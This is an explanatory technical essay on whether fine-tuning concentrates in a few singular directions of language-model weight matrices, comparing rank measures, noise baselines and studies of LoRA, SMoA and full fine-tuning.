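# Does fine-tuning concentrate in a few directions of a model's weights, and what would that show about what it learns?

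## Weight matrices, singular directions and what counts as concentration

Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already finished its broad, general training. Developers use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant, or to improve it at a skill such as programming. It changes the numbers in the model's weight matrices, each of which can act along hundreds or thousands of independent directions. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning strengthens a few of these directions, concentrates the information about the new task there, and leaves the model's internal representations otherwise much the same. In *SMoA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) infer something like this from the spectra of whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning.

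If fine-tuning concentrates in a few directions of a model's weights, the fine-tuned model is the old model plus a small adjustment that researchers could isolate, inspect and perhaps remove. Otherwise, researchers who look only at the few strongest directions will miss most of what the training did.

The hypothesis combines separate claims about the size of each part of the weight change, its effect on the model's behaviour, and how much of the learned information it holds. One of these claims could be true and another false. A large part has no effect if the model's activations have no component along its input direction, and a small part may hold a fact that no other part holds. Linear algebra gives exact measures of size, but measuring an effect on behaviour requires an experiment on the running model, and measuring information is harder still.

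### The matrix and its update

A language model represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The model's layers transform this vector in sequence, mostly through multiplication by weight matrices. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the token at that layer. Multiplying a vector x of n numbers by a matrix W with m rows and n columns gives a vector Wx of m numbers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the query matrices, which help decide which earlier tokens a token draws on, are 896 by 896. The feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, are 4,864 by 896 or 896 by 4,864.

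Write W₀ for a matrix of the base model and W for the same matrix after fine-tuning. The weight update is the difference:

ΔW = W − W₀

For any input x, the new output is W₀x + ΔWx. The update ΔW is therefore itself a map, whose output adds to that of W₀.

Training methods differ in where the training signal comes from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts x with example answers y and adjust the weights to make each answer token more probable given the prompt and the preceding tokens, by maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) over all tokens of all answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from examples. A checker scores them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or running a program against tests, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

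A separate choice is which weights may move. Full fine-tuning lets every one of them change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory, freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices in its place: A, with r rows, and B, with r columns. The layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

so that ΔW = BA, up to a constant scaling factor. B starts at zero, and with it the update. The product Ax squeezes the input down to r numbers before B expands them again, so whatever A discards cannot influence the result, and the update can act along at most r independent directions. The saving is large. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with r = 8, the two thin matrices hold about 65,000 numbers against nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

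Hu and colleagues chose this form because they suspected that the changes fine-tuning makes have a low "intrinsic rank" anyway. On GPT-3, where the full rank of a matrix is as high as 12,288, they found that an r of one or two could be enough. But a LoRA update is built to have few directions, so finding few directions in one is little evidence about fine-tuning in general. LoRA may also produce strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that full fine-tuning does not.

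### Singular directions and their strengths

"Direction" has an exact meaning in this debate, and it comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD). Any matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ, called the singular value. It multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A singular direction is a matched pair of vᵢ and uᵢ. By convention, the strengths are numbered from largest to smallest, starting with σ₁. The strongest directions are called the leading ones, and the weakest form the tail. The full list of strengths is the matrix's spectrum, and the number of nonzero strengths is its rank.

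The decomposition suits the question because, by a classical theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to the original than the sum of the first k parts. Researchers can therefore reduce an update to its leading directions, add the reduced update to the base model and measure how the resulting model behaves. This is called a truncation test.

The spectral energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, E = σ₁² + σ₂² + …, which also equals the sum of its squared entries. Cumulative energy is the share of E in the first k directions, (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/E. Some authors use "spectral mass" to mean energy, while others use it for the unsquared singular values, and the choice affects how concentrated a matrix looks. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(10, 4, 1) has singular values 10, 4 and 1. The top direction has 67% of their sum (10/15) but 85% of the energy (100/117).

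A matrix is concentrated when a large share of its energy lies in few singular directions. Researchers have several ways to turn this into a number. Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction:

stable rank = E / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 when only one direction has non-zero strength, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero strengths are equal. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it for numerical work because, unlike the ordinary rank, it changes continuously with the matrix. Adding a trace of noise to a rank-one matrix raises its ordinary rank to the maximum but hardly changes its stable rank.

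Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed as a real-valued extension of rank, uses entropy. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

This measure equals 10 for ten equal strengths and falls as the strengths become less equal. Two other measures are also common. The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold at least 90% of the energy. The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ = σᵢ²/E is a direction's share of the total energy E.

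These measures can differ widely for the same matrix. For diag(10, 4, 1), the ordinary rank is 3, the effective rank 2.23, the 90% energy rank 2, the participation ratio 1.33 and the stable rank 1.17. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, explains the spread by placing several of them in one family, (Σpᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)), where pᵢ is the share of energy in direction i. The formula counts the non-zero directions at α = 0, gives the participation ratio at α = 2, and approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. The higher α is, the more the strongest directions dominate the result. The measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a spectrum with a few strong directions and a long weak tail has many directions but an outsized share of its energy in the top few.

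Papers also use the names of these measures inconsistently. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sampling from Large Matrices*, call the stable rank "numerical rank", and according to *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) it has also been called "effective rank". In *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from models, "effective rank" means the number of directions that capture 95% of ΔW. From here on, "effective rank" refers only to Roy and Vetterli's entropy measure.

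LoRA's r only sets an upper limit on an adapter's effective rank. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained adapters with r = 896 on a mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions. They measured an effective rank of 361, which means the adapters used their available directions unevenly.

### Three questions about one update

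"Is fine-tuning concentrated?" can mean three different things:

- How does the spectrum of the whole matrix change between W₀ and W?
- How concentrated is the update ΔW itself?
- Where does ΔW point, relative to the singular directions of W₀?

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. The base matrix is diag(10, 4, 1), and there are three possible updates, each with an energy of 9.

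| Update | Stable rank of ΔW | Singular values of W | Turn of the top input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to the first diagonal entry | 1 | 13, 4, 1 | none |
| Add √3 to every diagonal entry | 3 | 11.73, 5.73, 2.73 | none |
| Put 3 in row 1, column 3 | 1 | 10.44, 4, 0.96 | about 17° |

When most people speak of concentration, they have in mind an update like adding 3 to the first entry, which strengthens a direction that was already strong. Adding √3 to every diagonal entry spreads the update as evenly as possible, but it doesn't rotate any directions. Each input direction of the base matrix still maps to the same output direction, only more strongly.

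Putting 3 in row 1, column 3 gives a rank-one update, which is perfectly concentrated. It connects the weakest input direction of the base matrix to its strongest output direction. For the input (0, 0, 1), the output changes from (0, 0, 1) to (3, 0, 1), which is more than three times as long and points mostly along the base matrix's strongest output direction. The singular values of the whole matrix hardly move, so somebody who compared only the spectra before and after the update would miss this change. It is visible in the singular directions, because the top input direction tilts by about 17 degrees towards the third coordinate, while the top output direction turns by less than two.

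Weyl's inequality explains why the spectrum barely changes. Each singular value of the fine-tuned matrix W can differ from the corresponding one of the base matrix W₀ by at most the largest singular value of the update ΔW. If the update is small relative to the base matrix, the largest singular values must therefore stay almost the same, whatever effect the update has on the model.

Altaf tested how much this matters in practice, using the argument in *Timber* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) that post-training must be superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weight matrices. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real post-training update changed the effective rank by 0.13%. Adding random updates of the same size to the base model changed it by only about 0.5%, but reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. An update with exactly the same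 singular values as the real one, but random directions, left accuracy at 5.8%, whereas the real update produces an instruct model that scores 64.5%. Because these two updates have identical singular values, the difference in accuracy comes entirely from their directions.

Researchers have two main ways to measure where singular vectors point. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the absolute value of the cosine between the i-th singular vector before fine-tuning and the i-th after. It is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if it has turned by 90 degrees. They also compute the same cosine between the i-th singular vectors of ΔW and W₀, to see whether the update runs along existing directions. For the entry in row 1, column 3, the second cosine is 1 on the output side and 0 on the input side.

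Matching directions by their place in the order can show a change even when no direction has turned. For example, adding 0.2 to the last entry of diag(10, 4, 3.9) swaps the second and third directions, so both cosines drop to zero. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, avoid much of this problem by comparing whole subspaces. They average the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces spanned by the 32 leading directions before and after fine-tuning, so reordering directions within the 32 doesn't affect the result. They report this overlap together with the effective rank of the update and its relative size, which is the square root of the ratio of ΔW's energy to W₀'s. All three toy updates have the same relative size, about 0.28.

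In real models, too, an update can be broad while the leading directions survive. When Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3, an image model, to map crops from satellite pictures, the update's effective rank was 76% of the maximum, and the leading subspaces before and after fine-tuning had an overlap of 0.91. A finding that fine-tuning preserves the base model's directions is therefore not evidence that the update is concentrated in a few directions.

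### Few changed entries and few changed directions

"Sparse" can also cause confusion. A sparse matrix usually means one whose entries are mostly zero, but in the hypothesis about fine-tuning, a "sparse set of directions" means a small number of directions. A matrix can have either property without the other.

A matrix can have few non-zero entries and still have a high rank. The 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so only one entry in a thousand is non-zero, but its rank is 1,000 and every direction has the same strength. A matrix of the same size filled with ones has a million non-zero entries but a rank of one, because it only adds up the input and copies the total to every output. LoRA updates are usually dense like this second matrix. Even with r = 1, the product BA changes every entry of the weight matrix unless A or B contains zeros.

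Real updates can also leave many weights unchanged without being low-rank, partly because of rounding. Developers often store weights in a format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant bits, so a change that is too small is rounded away. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored the weights this way, between 77% and 98% of them never changed. Altaf also examined the post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers release the intermediate versions. In its reinforcement learning stage, 52% of the update's entries are exactly zero, yet 92% of its singular values exceed one hundredth of the largest, which makes the update nearly full-rank by that standard. Much of that count may be an artefact, because rounding errors add many tiny singular values. Either way, we can't infer the number of changed directions from the share of unchanged weights.

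### What noise looks like

A stable rank of 40, out of a possible 896, can be judged low only against a baseline, and the natural baseline is a matrix of pure noise.

A random matrix favours no direction in advance, but its singular values are unequal and follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. If a large m by n matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values fall between s|√n − √m| and s(√n + √m), in a smooth hump called the bulk. For a square matrix, the bulk runs from zero to 2s√n. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) uses the law to look for learned structure. The weight matrices of an untrained network follow it closely. After training, some kinds of matrix, especially the query matrices, have singular values well outside the bulk, while the singular values of the matrices that produce the attention step's output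 stay much closer to the bulk.

The law also fixes the stable rank of noise. The total energy is about s²mn and the strongest direction has energy s²(√m + √n)², so

stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

The stable rank of a square matrix of random noise is about a quarter of its full rank. An 896 by 896 noise matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 224, even though none of that concentration was learned. Longer, thinner noise matrices have flatter spectra, and for noise the size of the same model's 4,864 by 896 matrices, the stable rank is 49% of the maximum.

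Altaf compared an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B with noise in this way. The noise was the difference between two random initialisations of the model. The figures are averages over the model's attention and feed-forward matrices, as a share of the maximum rank.

| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Update below noise by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97% | 99.6% | 2% |
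| Effective rank | 82% | 93% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 54% | 72% | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 44% | 78% |

The update has a few directions that stand out clearly from noise, but a long tail of other directions holds most of its energy. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, seven times its share in noise, and almost 96% lies elsewhere. Someone who reads only the top row will call the update diffuse, as Altaf admits to having done at the start of the project, while the bottom row alone makes it look concentrated. The hypothesis needs much stronger concentration than this, closer to a few directions holding nearly all the energy, at least if energy is any guide to information.

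The baseline also helps in interpreting published results. In *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026), which is about removing spurious cues from fine-tuned models, 90% of an update's energy is spread over about 73% to 78% of its directions. That is as broad as the noise average for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the comparison is rough because the noise value depends on the matrices' shapes.

The comparison with noise has two limits. A direction inside the bulk may still matter, since a useful change can be weak enough to hide among random ones. The difference between two models can also be much more concentrated than noise when neither was fine-tuned from the other. Altaf found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B was not trained from the main release of the base model, which is the obvious candidate for its parent. The weights of the two had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so they did not even share a random starting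 point. The difference between them had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 33.6% for noise and 8.0% for the true SFT update, measured from the right parent.

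## The view that fine-tuning strengthens a few directions the base model barely used

This view began with the question of why a few thousand examples are often enough to fine-tune a language model with hundreds of millions of weights or more. One explanation is that pre-training, the broad training that produces the base model, has already built nearly everything a new task needs, so fine-tuning has only a few adjustments left to make.

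### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to count these adjustments. They let the weights move only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. If θ₀ is the list of all the base model's weights, the weights during training are

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers. Training changes only z. The smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning, which they write d₉₀, is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. Where ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, for example, the target is 76.5%.

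RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, needed only 207 trainable numbers for MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 for QQP, a similar test on pairs of questions with about 363,000 training examples. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. When Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, this number, d₉₀, fell steadily as pre-training went on. Among published models, it was generally lower in the larger ones. They interpret d₉₀ as the length of the shortest description of a task, given the base model. The 207 numbers for MRPC take up less than a kilobyte.

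But d₉₀ counts adjustments to all the weights together, so a low d₉₀ doesn't imply that the update to each matrix has low rank. Changing one number in z changes every weight matrix, each along its own random pattern of nearly full rank. Even with d = 1, the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have a stable rank of about 1,024, the same as random noise. Low rank doesn't imply a low intrinsic dimension either. Specifying a single rank-one update to that matrix takes 8,191 numbers, about 40 times the d₉₀ of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, which covers all the model's matrices.

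The subspaces were also random. If almost any small subspace contains a decent solution, then there are many decent solutions, and the experiment can't show which of them ordinary training finds. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that standard gradient descent works within such a low-dimensional space, although they thought the experiments suggested that it does.

### The amplification factor in GPT-3

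Hu and colleagues made the stronger claim that the update to each individual matrix needs only a few directions. When they put LoRA adapters on GPT-3's query and value matrices, accuracy on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, was 73.4% with r = 1 and 73.5% with r = 64. The strongest input direction in the trained r = 8 adapter overlapped heavily with the strongest in the r = 64 adapter. The other directions did not, and Hu and colleagues suspected that these were mostly noise from training. They didn't expect a small r to work for every task, since a task in a language the model had not been trained on, for example, might need a much larger one.

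Hu and colleagues then compared the update's directions with the base matrix W₀, using the query matrix in layer 48 of GPT-3's 96 layers. Let the columns of V be the update's r input directions and the columns of U its r output directions. Each entry of the r by r table UᵀW₀V measures how strongly W₀ connects one of those input directions to one of those output directions. The size of a table or matrix here is the square root of its energy. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with W₀'s own leading directions and with random ones.

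| Quantity | r = 4 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of UᵀW₀V, update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Size of UᵀW₀V, base matrix's leading directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Size of UᵀW₀V, random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Size of the update ΔW | 6.91 | 3.57 |

The amplification factor is the size of the update divided by the size of the base matrix's component in the same directions. It is 6.91/0.32, or about 21.5, for r = 4 and about 2 for r = 64. The base matrix is 16 times stronger in the r = 4 update's four directions than in random ones, but 68 times weaker than in its own top four. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features that the base model learned but did not emphasise, and that the few features that need amplifying probably differ from task to task.

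However, a high factor is weak evidence of amplification. For random directions, the expected size of the table is the size of the whole base matrix, 61.95, times r/12,288. That gives 0.02 for r = 4 and 0.32 for r = 64, close to the measured values. An update of the same size in four random directions would therefore have a factor of about 340, far above the real update's 21.5, without amplifying anything in particular. With random directions, the factor would also fall faster as r rises from 4 to 64, from about 340 to about 11, so the real factor's fall from 21.5 to 2 doesn't show that only a few directions matter.

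The evidence that supports the claim is the 16-fold excess over random directions, which suggests that the update is not independent of the existing weights. But the excess doesn't show whether the update strengthens existing connections, because squaring the entries discards their signs. An update that cancelled a connection would score the same as one that reinforced it.

### Evidence from full fine-tuning

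All of these GPT-3 updates came from LoRA, which limits their rank by design. Si, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Specific Directions*, looked for a similar pattern in full fine-tuning. They also objected to the LoRA paper's account, in which a task's directions depend on whatever the adapter happens to learn. They defined task-specific directions as the singular directions of the base matrix whose strength changes by the largest proportion:

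δᵢ = |uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ| / σᵢ

Here uᵢ, vᵢ and σᵢ all come from the base matrix. After full fine-tuning on commonsense questions, only a few directions in layer 16 of LLaMA-7B had a high rate of change, and these were mostly weak directions of the base matrix, though not the very weakest. The pattern was much the same in Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematics. These results are better evidence for the view than any adapter can provide.

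Dividing by σᵢ favours weak directions. Suppose an update adds √3 to every diagonal entry of diag(10, 4, 1). The rates of change are 17%, 43% and 173%, so the weakest direction appears to have changed ten times as much as the strongest. The measure also considers only matched pairs of input and output directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these are 4,096 of almost 17 million pairs. An update that puts a 3 in row 1, column 3 of diag(10, 4, 1) has a rate of zero for all three directions. Si and colleagues leave out unmatched pairs because the base matrix has zero strength there, which would make any change look enormous. This is a good reason not to use a ratio for those pairs, but it doesn't show that changes there are unimportant.

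They also found that LoRA can predict the directions that full fine-tuning changes most. Of the eight directions with the highest rates under LoRA, about six were typically among the top 16 under full fine-tuning. Some of this agreement arises because both rates have the same σᵢ in the denominator.

### SMoA and its histograms

The most explicit claim of concentration comes from Liu and colleagues, who designed SMoA, the Spectrum Modulation Adapter, to reach directions that LoRA leaves out. SMoA first uses the SVD of the base matrix to reorder its rows and columns, so that those with similar roles in the spectrum are next to each other. It then divides the reordered matrix into a K by K grid and trains an update only for the blocks on the diagonal. For a diagonal block Mₖ, the update is

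ΔMₖ = (BₖAₖ) ⊙ Mₖ

where Aₖ and Bₖ are thin matrices with an inner width of r/K, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each weight in the block thus changes in proportion to its current value, and the weights outside the diagonal blocks stay fixed. Finally, SMoA undoes the reordering and adds the result to the base matrix.

Multiplying entry by entry allows the update to a block to have a rank of up to r/K times the rank of the block itself. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 32 and K = 2, the whole update can have full rank, while a LoRA update can have a rank of at most 32. On Llama-2-7B, SMoA with these settings averaged 81.85% over eight commonsense tests, compared with 77.61% for LoRA with r = 32.

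To see what SMoA changes, Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For the attention key matrix in each of the model's 32 layers, they plotted histograms of the singular values before and after training, along with the Marchenko–Pastur curve, which shows the distribution expected from noise.

They also plotted an overlap score from Staats and colleagues. To compute it, researchers record the activations entering a layer and find the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, which are perpendicular axes along which the activations vary. The score for an input direction is its cosine with the closest of these axes. A high score means that the weight matrix responds to its input along a direction close to one of them.

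| Layers | Histogram after training | Overlap with activation axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Little change in layer 0, then a bump at middling strengths | Rises at middling to high strengths |
| 4–11 | Sharp peak near 2, with a long, sparse right tail | Near zero for weak directions, some high values for strong ones |
| 12–19 | Narrow band | Large outliers at high strengths in layers 14, 17, 18 and 19 |
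| 20–27 | Sharper peak | Mostly small, with spikes among strong directions |
| 28–31 | Narrowest peak | Several pronounced responses in layer 31 |

Before training, the singular values clustered near zero and tailed off smoothly. Liu and colleagues conclude in an appendix that fine-tuning "reorganizes the spectral mass into a more compact set of directions". In their account, the later layers adjust a few influential directions rather than rewriting the whole space of representations.

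The view has a plausible mechanism. Pre-training leaves each matrix with thousands of weak directions, and a new task may need only a few of them to be much stronger. Because these directions start out weak, a small update can multiply their strength without changing the strong directions that support the model's general abilities. That would explain why tiny adapters work and why adapters of different sizes share their strongest direction. Staats and colleagues offer some support from outside the work on adapters. They found that removing a model's smallest singular values seemed harmless before task-specific fine-tuning but did significant damage afterwards. Some researchers also report that RLVR updates avoid the base matrix's leading directions. The main rival view, closer to that of Yu and colleagues, is that fine-tuning reinforces directions that were already strong.

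### What a narrow peak means

The histograms don't support the conclusion that Liu and colleagues draw from them. A histogram of singular values has strength on the horizontal axis and the number of directions on the vertical axis, so a tall, narrow peak means that many directions have about the same strength. Here are two matrices with the same energy, 16:

| Singular values | Histogram | Stable rank |
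|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | One narrow peak at 2 | 4 |
| √13, 1, 1, 1 | Peak at 1 and a lone value at 3.6 | 1.23 |

A matrix's energy is spread most evenly when all its singular values are equal, which gives the narrowest possible peak. If the energy were concentrated in a few directions, a few singular values would be much larger than the rest. If fine-tuning does move most of the singular values from near zero to a narrow band around 2, it makes the bulk of the spectrum flatter.

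Such a shift also requires an update with many directions. By Weyl's inequality, an update with k directions (rank k) can change the number of singular values above any threshold by at most k. Llama-2-7B's key matrices have 4,096 singular values each, so an update with 32 directions could move fewer than 1% of them past any threshold. Visibly shifting the whole histogram would take hundreds or thousands of directions.

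This argument assumes that both histograms use the same scale, but Liu and colleagues plot "normalized" singular values without defining the normalisation. Staats and colleagues, whose analysis they follow, fit the noise curve using each matrix's own variance. If SMoA's plots rescale each matrix by its own variance, the squared values must average about 1 in a square matrix, so at most a quarter of the directions can be near 2. That could still be a thousand directions. If the plots instead use the base matrix's scale, a fine-tuned matrix with nearly all its values near 2 would have a sum of squared singular values about four times the base matrix's, and the update would have to be at least about as large as the base matrix. The GPT-3 update with r = 4 was only 11% as large as its base matrix. Neither interpretation fits a small adjustment to a few directions.

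The histograms contain some isolated high values, which could be a real sign of concentration, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much energy they hold. It is also unclear whether these directions were weak in the base model, partly because the paper uses "tail" in two senses. In the histograms, the tail is the right-hand end, where the strongest directions are, but in the argument for SMoA it means the weaker directions beyond the first r. Showing that a strong direction used to be weak requires following its singular vectors from the base matrix to the fine-tuned one, which can't be done from a histogram. The next part of the same appendix describes the fine-tuned key matrices as encoding information in "a distributed high-rank subspace", which is close to the opposite of a compact set of directions.

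The overlap scores are also inconclusive. Staats and colleagues found high overlaps for directions outside the noise bulk in the released Llama-3.1-8B, including in its key matrices. High overlap is therefore common in trained weights, and only an increase in it could be an effect of fine-tuning. The score also doesn't measure how much the activations vary along the matching axis or whether the matrix's output there affects the model's answer.

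### Removing the tail

Liu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly with an ablation, which means removing part of a model and measuring the effect. They removed the tail of SMoA's update ΔW from one or more kinds of attention matrix and repeated the eight commonsense tests.

| Tail removed from | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.85% | – |
| Query matrices | 81.79% | 0.06 |
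| Key matrices | 81.82% | 0.03 |
| Value matrices | 81.75% | 0.10 |
| All three | 79.56% | 2.29 |

The loss from removing all three tails is 12 times the sum of the separate losses, so the matrices can apparently compensate for one another. The key matrices, which supply the histograms, matter least on their own.

The paper's discussion suggests that "tail" means the weaker directions of the update. If so, the ablation is evidence against strong concentration, because directions outside the leading few contribute to accuracy. If it means the strong outliers instead, removing them from the key matrices had remarkably little effect. Liu and colleagues give no cutoff for the tail and don't test removing the same number of leading directions. Without the base model's score on these tests, we can't tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning the 2.29 points represent. By contrast, *Shortcuts in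 the Tail* reports that fully fine-tuned models keep their task accuracy when the tail of the update is cut off.

SMoA's success is some evidence against the idea that a few directions are enough. Its updates had a higher measured rank than LoRA's at every setting of r, which Liu and colleagues present as a reason for its better results. Its average accuracy on the commonsense tests rose from 83.49% to 87.35% as r increased from 2 to 32, whereas GPT-3's accuracy on WikiSQL had barely improved with a larger r.

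The histograms also lack a comparison with full fine-tuning. SMoA can only rescale existing weights within certain blocks, and this restriction may have shaped the spectra as much as training on BoolQ did. An adapter that performs well shows at most that the directions it changes are sufficient for the task, not that unrestricted training would change the same ones.

Altaf's measurements of full fine-tuning give the view some support, because the updates are more concentrated than both the pretrained weights and noise. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank is 17.8% of the maximum for the pretrained weights and 9.7% for the SFT update. In SmolLM2-360M, another small open model, the figures are 14.0% and 2.5%.

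But the same experiments cast doubt on the inference that a concentrated update holds information about the task. Altaf also trained both models on Wikipedia articles with the words of each article in random order, which preserved the word frequencies but destroyed the sentences. This produced the most concentrated updates. The top direction held 9.0% of the energy in Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 4.2% for SFT, and 21.0% in SmolLM2-360M, compared with 8.3%. This may be because a model can adapt to scrambled text with a simple change, such as predicting common words more often regardless of context. If so, a concentrated update may be a sign that the model had little to learn.

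## The view that fine-tuning works within the base model's leading directions

The rival view is that fine-tuning works mainly through directions that were already strong in the base model. Pre-training presumably made them strong because they help with many tasks, so a new task can probably use them too. Versions of this view differ on whether fine-tuning keeps the leading directions of the base matrix fixed and only changes how strongly the model uses them, or rotates the directions themselves. Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers match directions before and after training.

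### Leading directions that stay put

Yu and colleagues compared published base models with their fine-tuned versions, including image classifiers, language models such as BERT and DeBERTa, and three models of brain recordings. In the feed-forward matrices, the 30 leading singular vectors mostly had high cosine similarities with the vectors in the same positions before fine-tuning. The similarities were lower in deeper layers and for vectors with smaller singular values.

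They then tested whether the remaining differences affected behaviour, using BERT models fine-tuned on four tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing a fine-tuned model's leading vectors with the base model's, while keeping the fine-tuned singular values, made almost no difference. Swapping up to 30 leading vectors between models fine-tuned for different tasks also had little effect, and sometimes improved performance. Putting random vectors or zeros in the same positions clearly harmed performance.

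These controls show that BERT needs its leading directions, but not that fine-tuning worked within them. Inserting a random vector is a much larger change than swapping two nearly identical ones, so it would do more damage whether or not fine-tuning had worked within those directions. The swap also left 738 of each matrix's 768 directions as they were after fine-tuning, and the task-specific learning could be in those.

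Yu and colleagues found that the strengths of the leading vectors, given by their singular values, hardly change either. In most of the image models they measured, the singular values changed by less than 3% overall. The large exceptions were models pre-trained on images paired with captions.

Small turns in many directions could explain where the change went, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. Suppose an update turns every input direction of a matrix by 6.3 degrees and does nothing else. The singular values stay the same and every cosine is 0.994, yet the update is 11% as large as the base matrix, which is the relative size of the GPT-3 update with r = 4. An update of ordinary size can therefore leave the cosines high and the spectrum stable.

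Yu and colleagues attribute the stability mainly to small updates. They divided the i-th singular value of ΔW by the i-th singular value of W₀ and found that smaller ratios went with higher cosines. In a few matrices, the update's strongest direction was about as strong as the base matrix's, but the leading direction stayed stable because the two pointed the same way. This alignment weakened quickly for smaller singular values. At the 100th position, the cosine between the update's singular vector and the base matrix's was below 0.1 in every model.

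The stability of the leading directions is less informative because it depends on the size of the update. Wedin's theorem limits how far an update can turn a singular direction. The sine of the angle is at most roughly the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between that direction's singular value and its neighbours'. In trained matrices, the leading singular values tend to be far apart and the lower ones close together, so a small random update would also preserve the leading directions and disturb the lower ones.

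Yu and colleagues offer one experiment against this deflationary reading. They fine-tuned a small image model on the same pictures with either true or shuffled labels, and the leading directions turned much further with shuffled labels than with true ones. They conclude that stability depends on the task sharing some structure with pre-training. But they don't compare the sizes of the two updates. Memorising arbitrary labels probably requires larger weight changes, so size could also explain the result.

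Their most direct test is a fine-tuning method that can act only within the leading directions. It writes the new matrix as

W = U(Σ + A)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the SVD of the base matrix, and A is zero except for a trainable k by k block in its top left corner. Entries on the diagonal of the block change the strengths of existing directions. Entries off the diagonal connect one direction's input to another's output, so the leading directions can turn, but only within the subspace that the first k of them span.

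With k = 300 in the feed-forward matrices of the last two layers of DeBERTa-v3-base, the method trains 360,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the model. It averaged 86.73 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Full fine-tuning averaged 88.25, and LoRA averaged about 88.6 with nearly four times as many trainable numbers as this method. BitFit, which trains only the constants that layers add to their outputs, scored 86.20 with 100,000 numbers.

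That is good for so few numbers, but it doesn't show that the leading directions are special. Scores improved until k reached about 300, or 39% of the available directions. When Yu and colleagues moved a block of 200 directions from the top of the spectrum to the middle or the bottom, performance on one GLUE task changed only modestly. The number of directions and the choice of layers mattered more than the directions' original strength.

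### Leading directions that turn

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, found almost the reverse pattern when they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions. In the matrices they sampled, the largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed. The top singular vectors were nearly perpendicular to those in the same positions before training, while the lower ones stayed similar. They conclude that full fine-tuning puts new knowledge into a few new, task-specific directions and preserves the rest of the structure. This would be strong concentration, and surprising, because new dominant directions are thought to be typical of LoRA rather than full fine-tuning.

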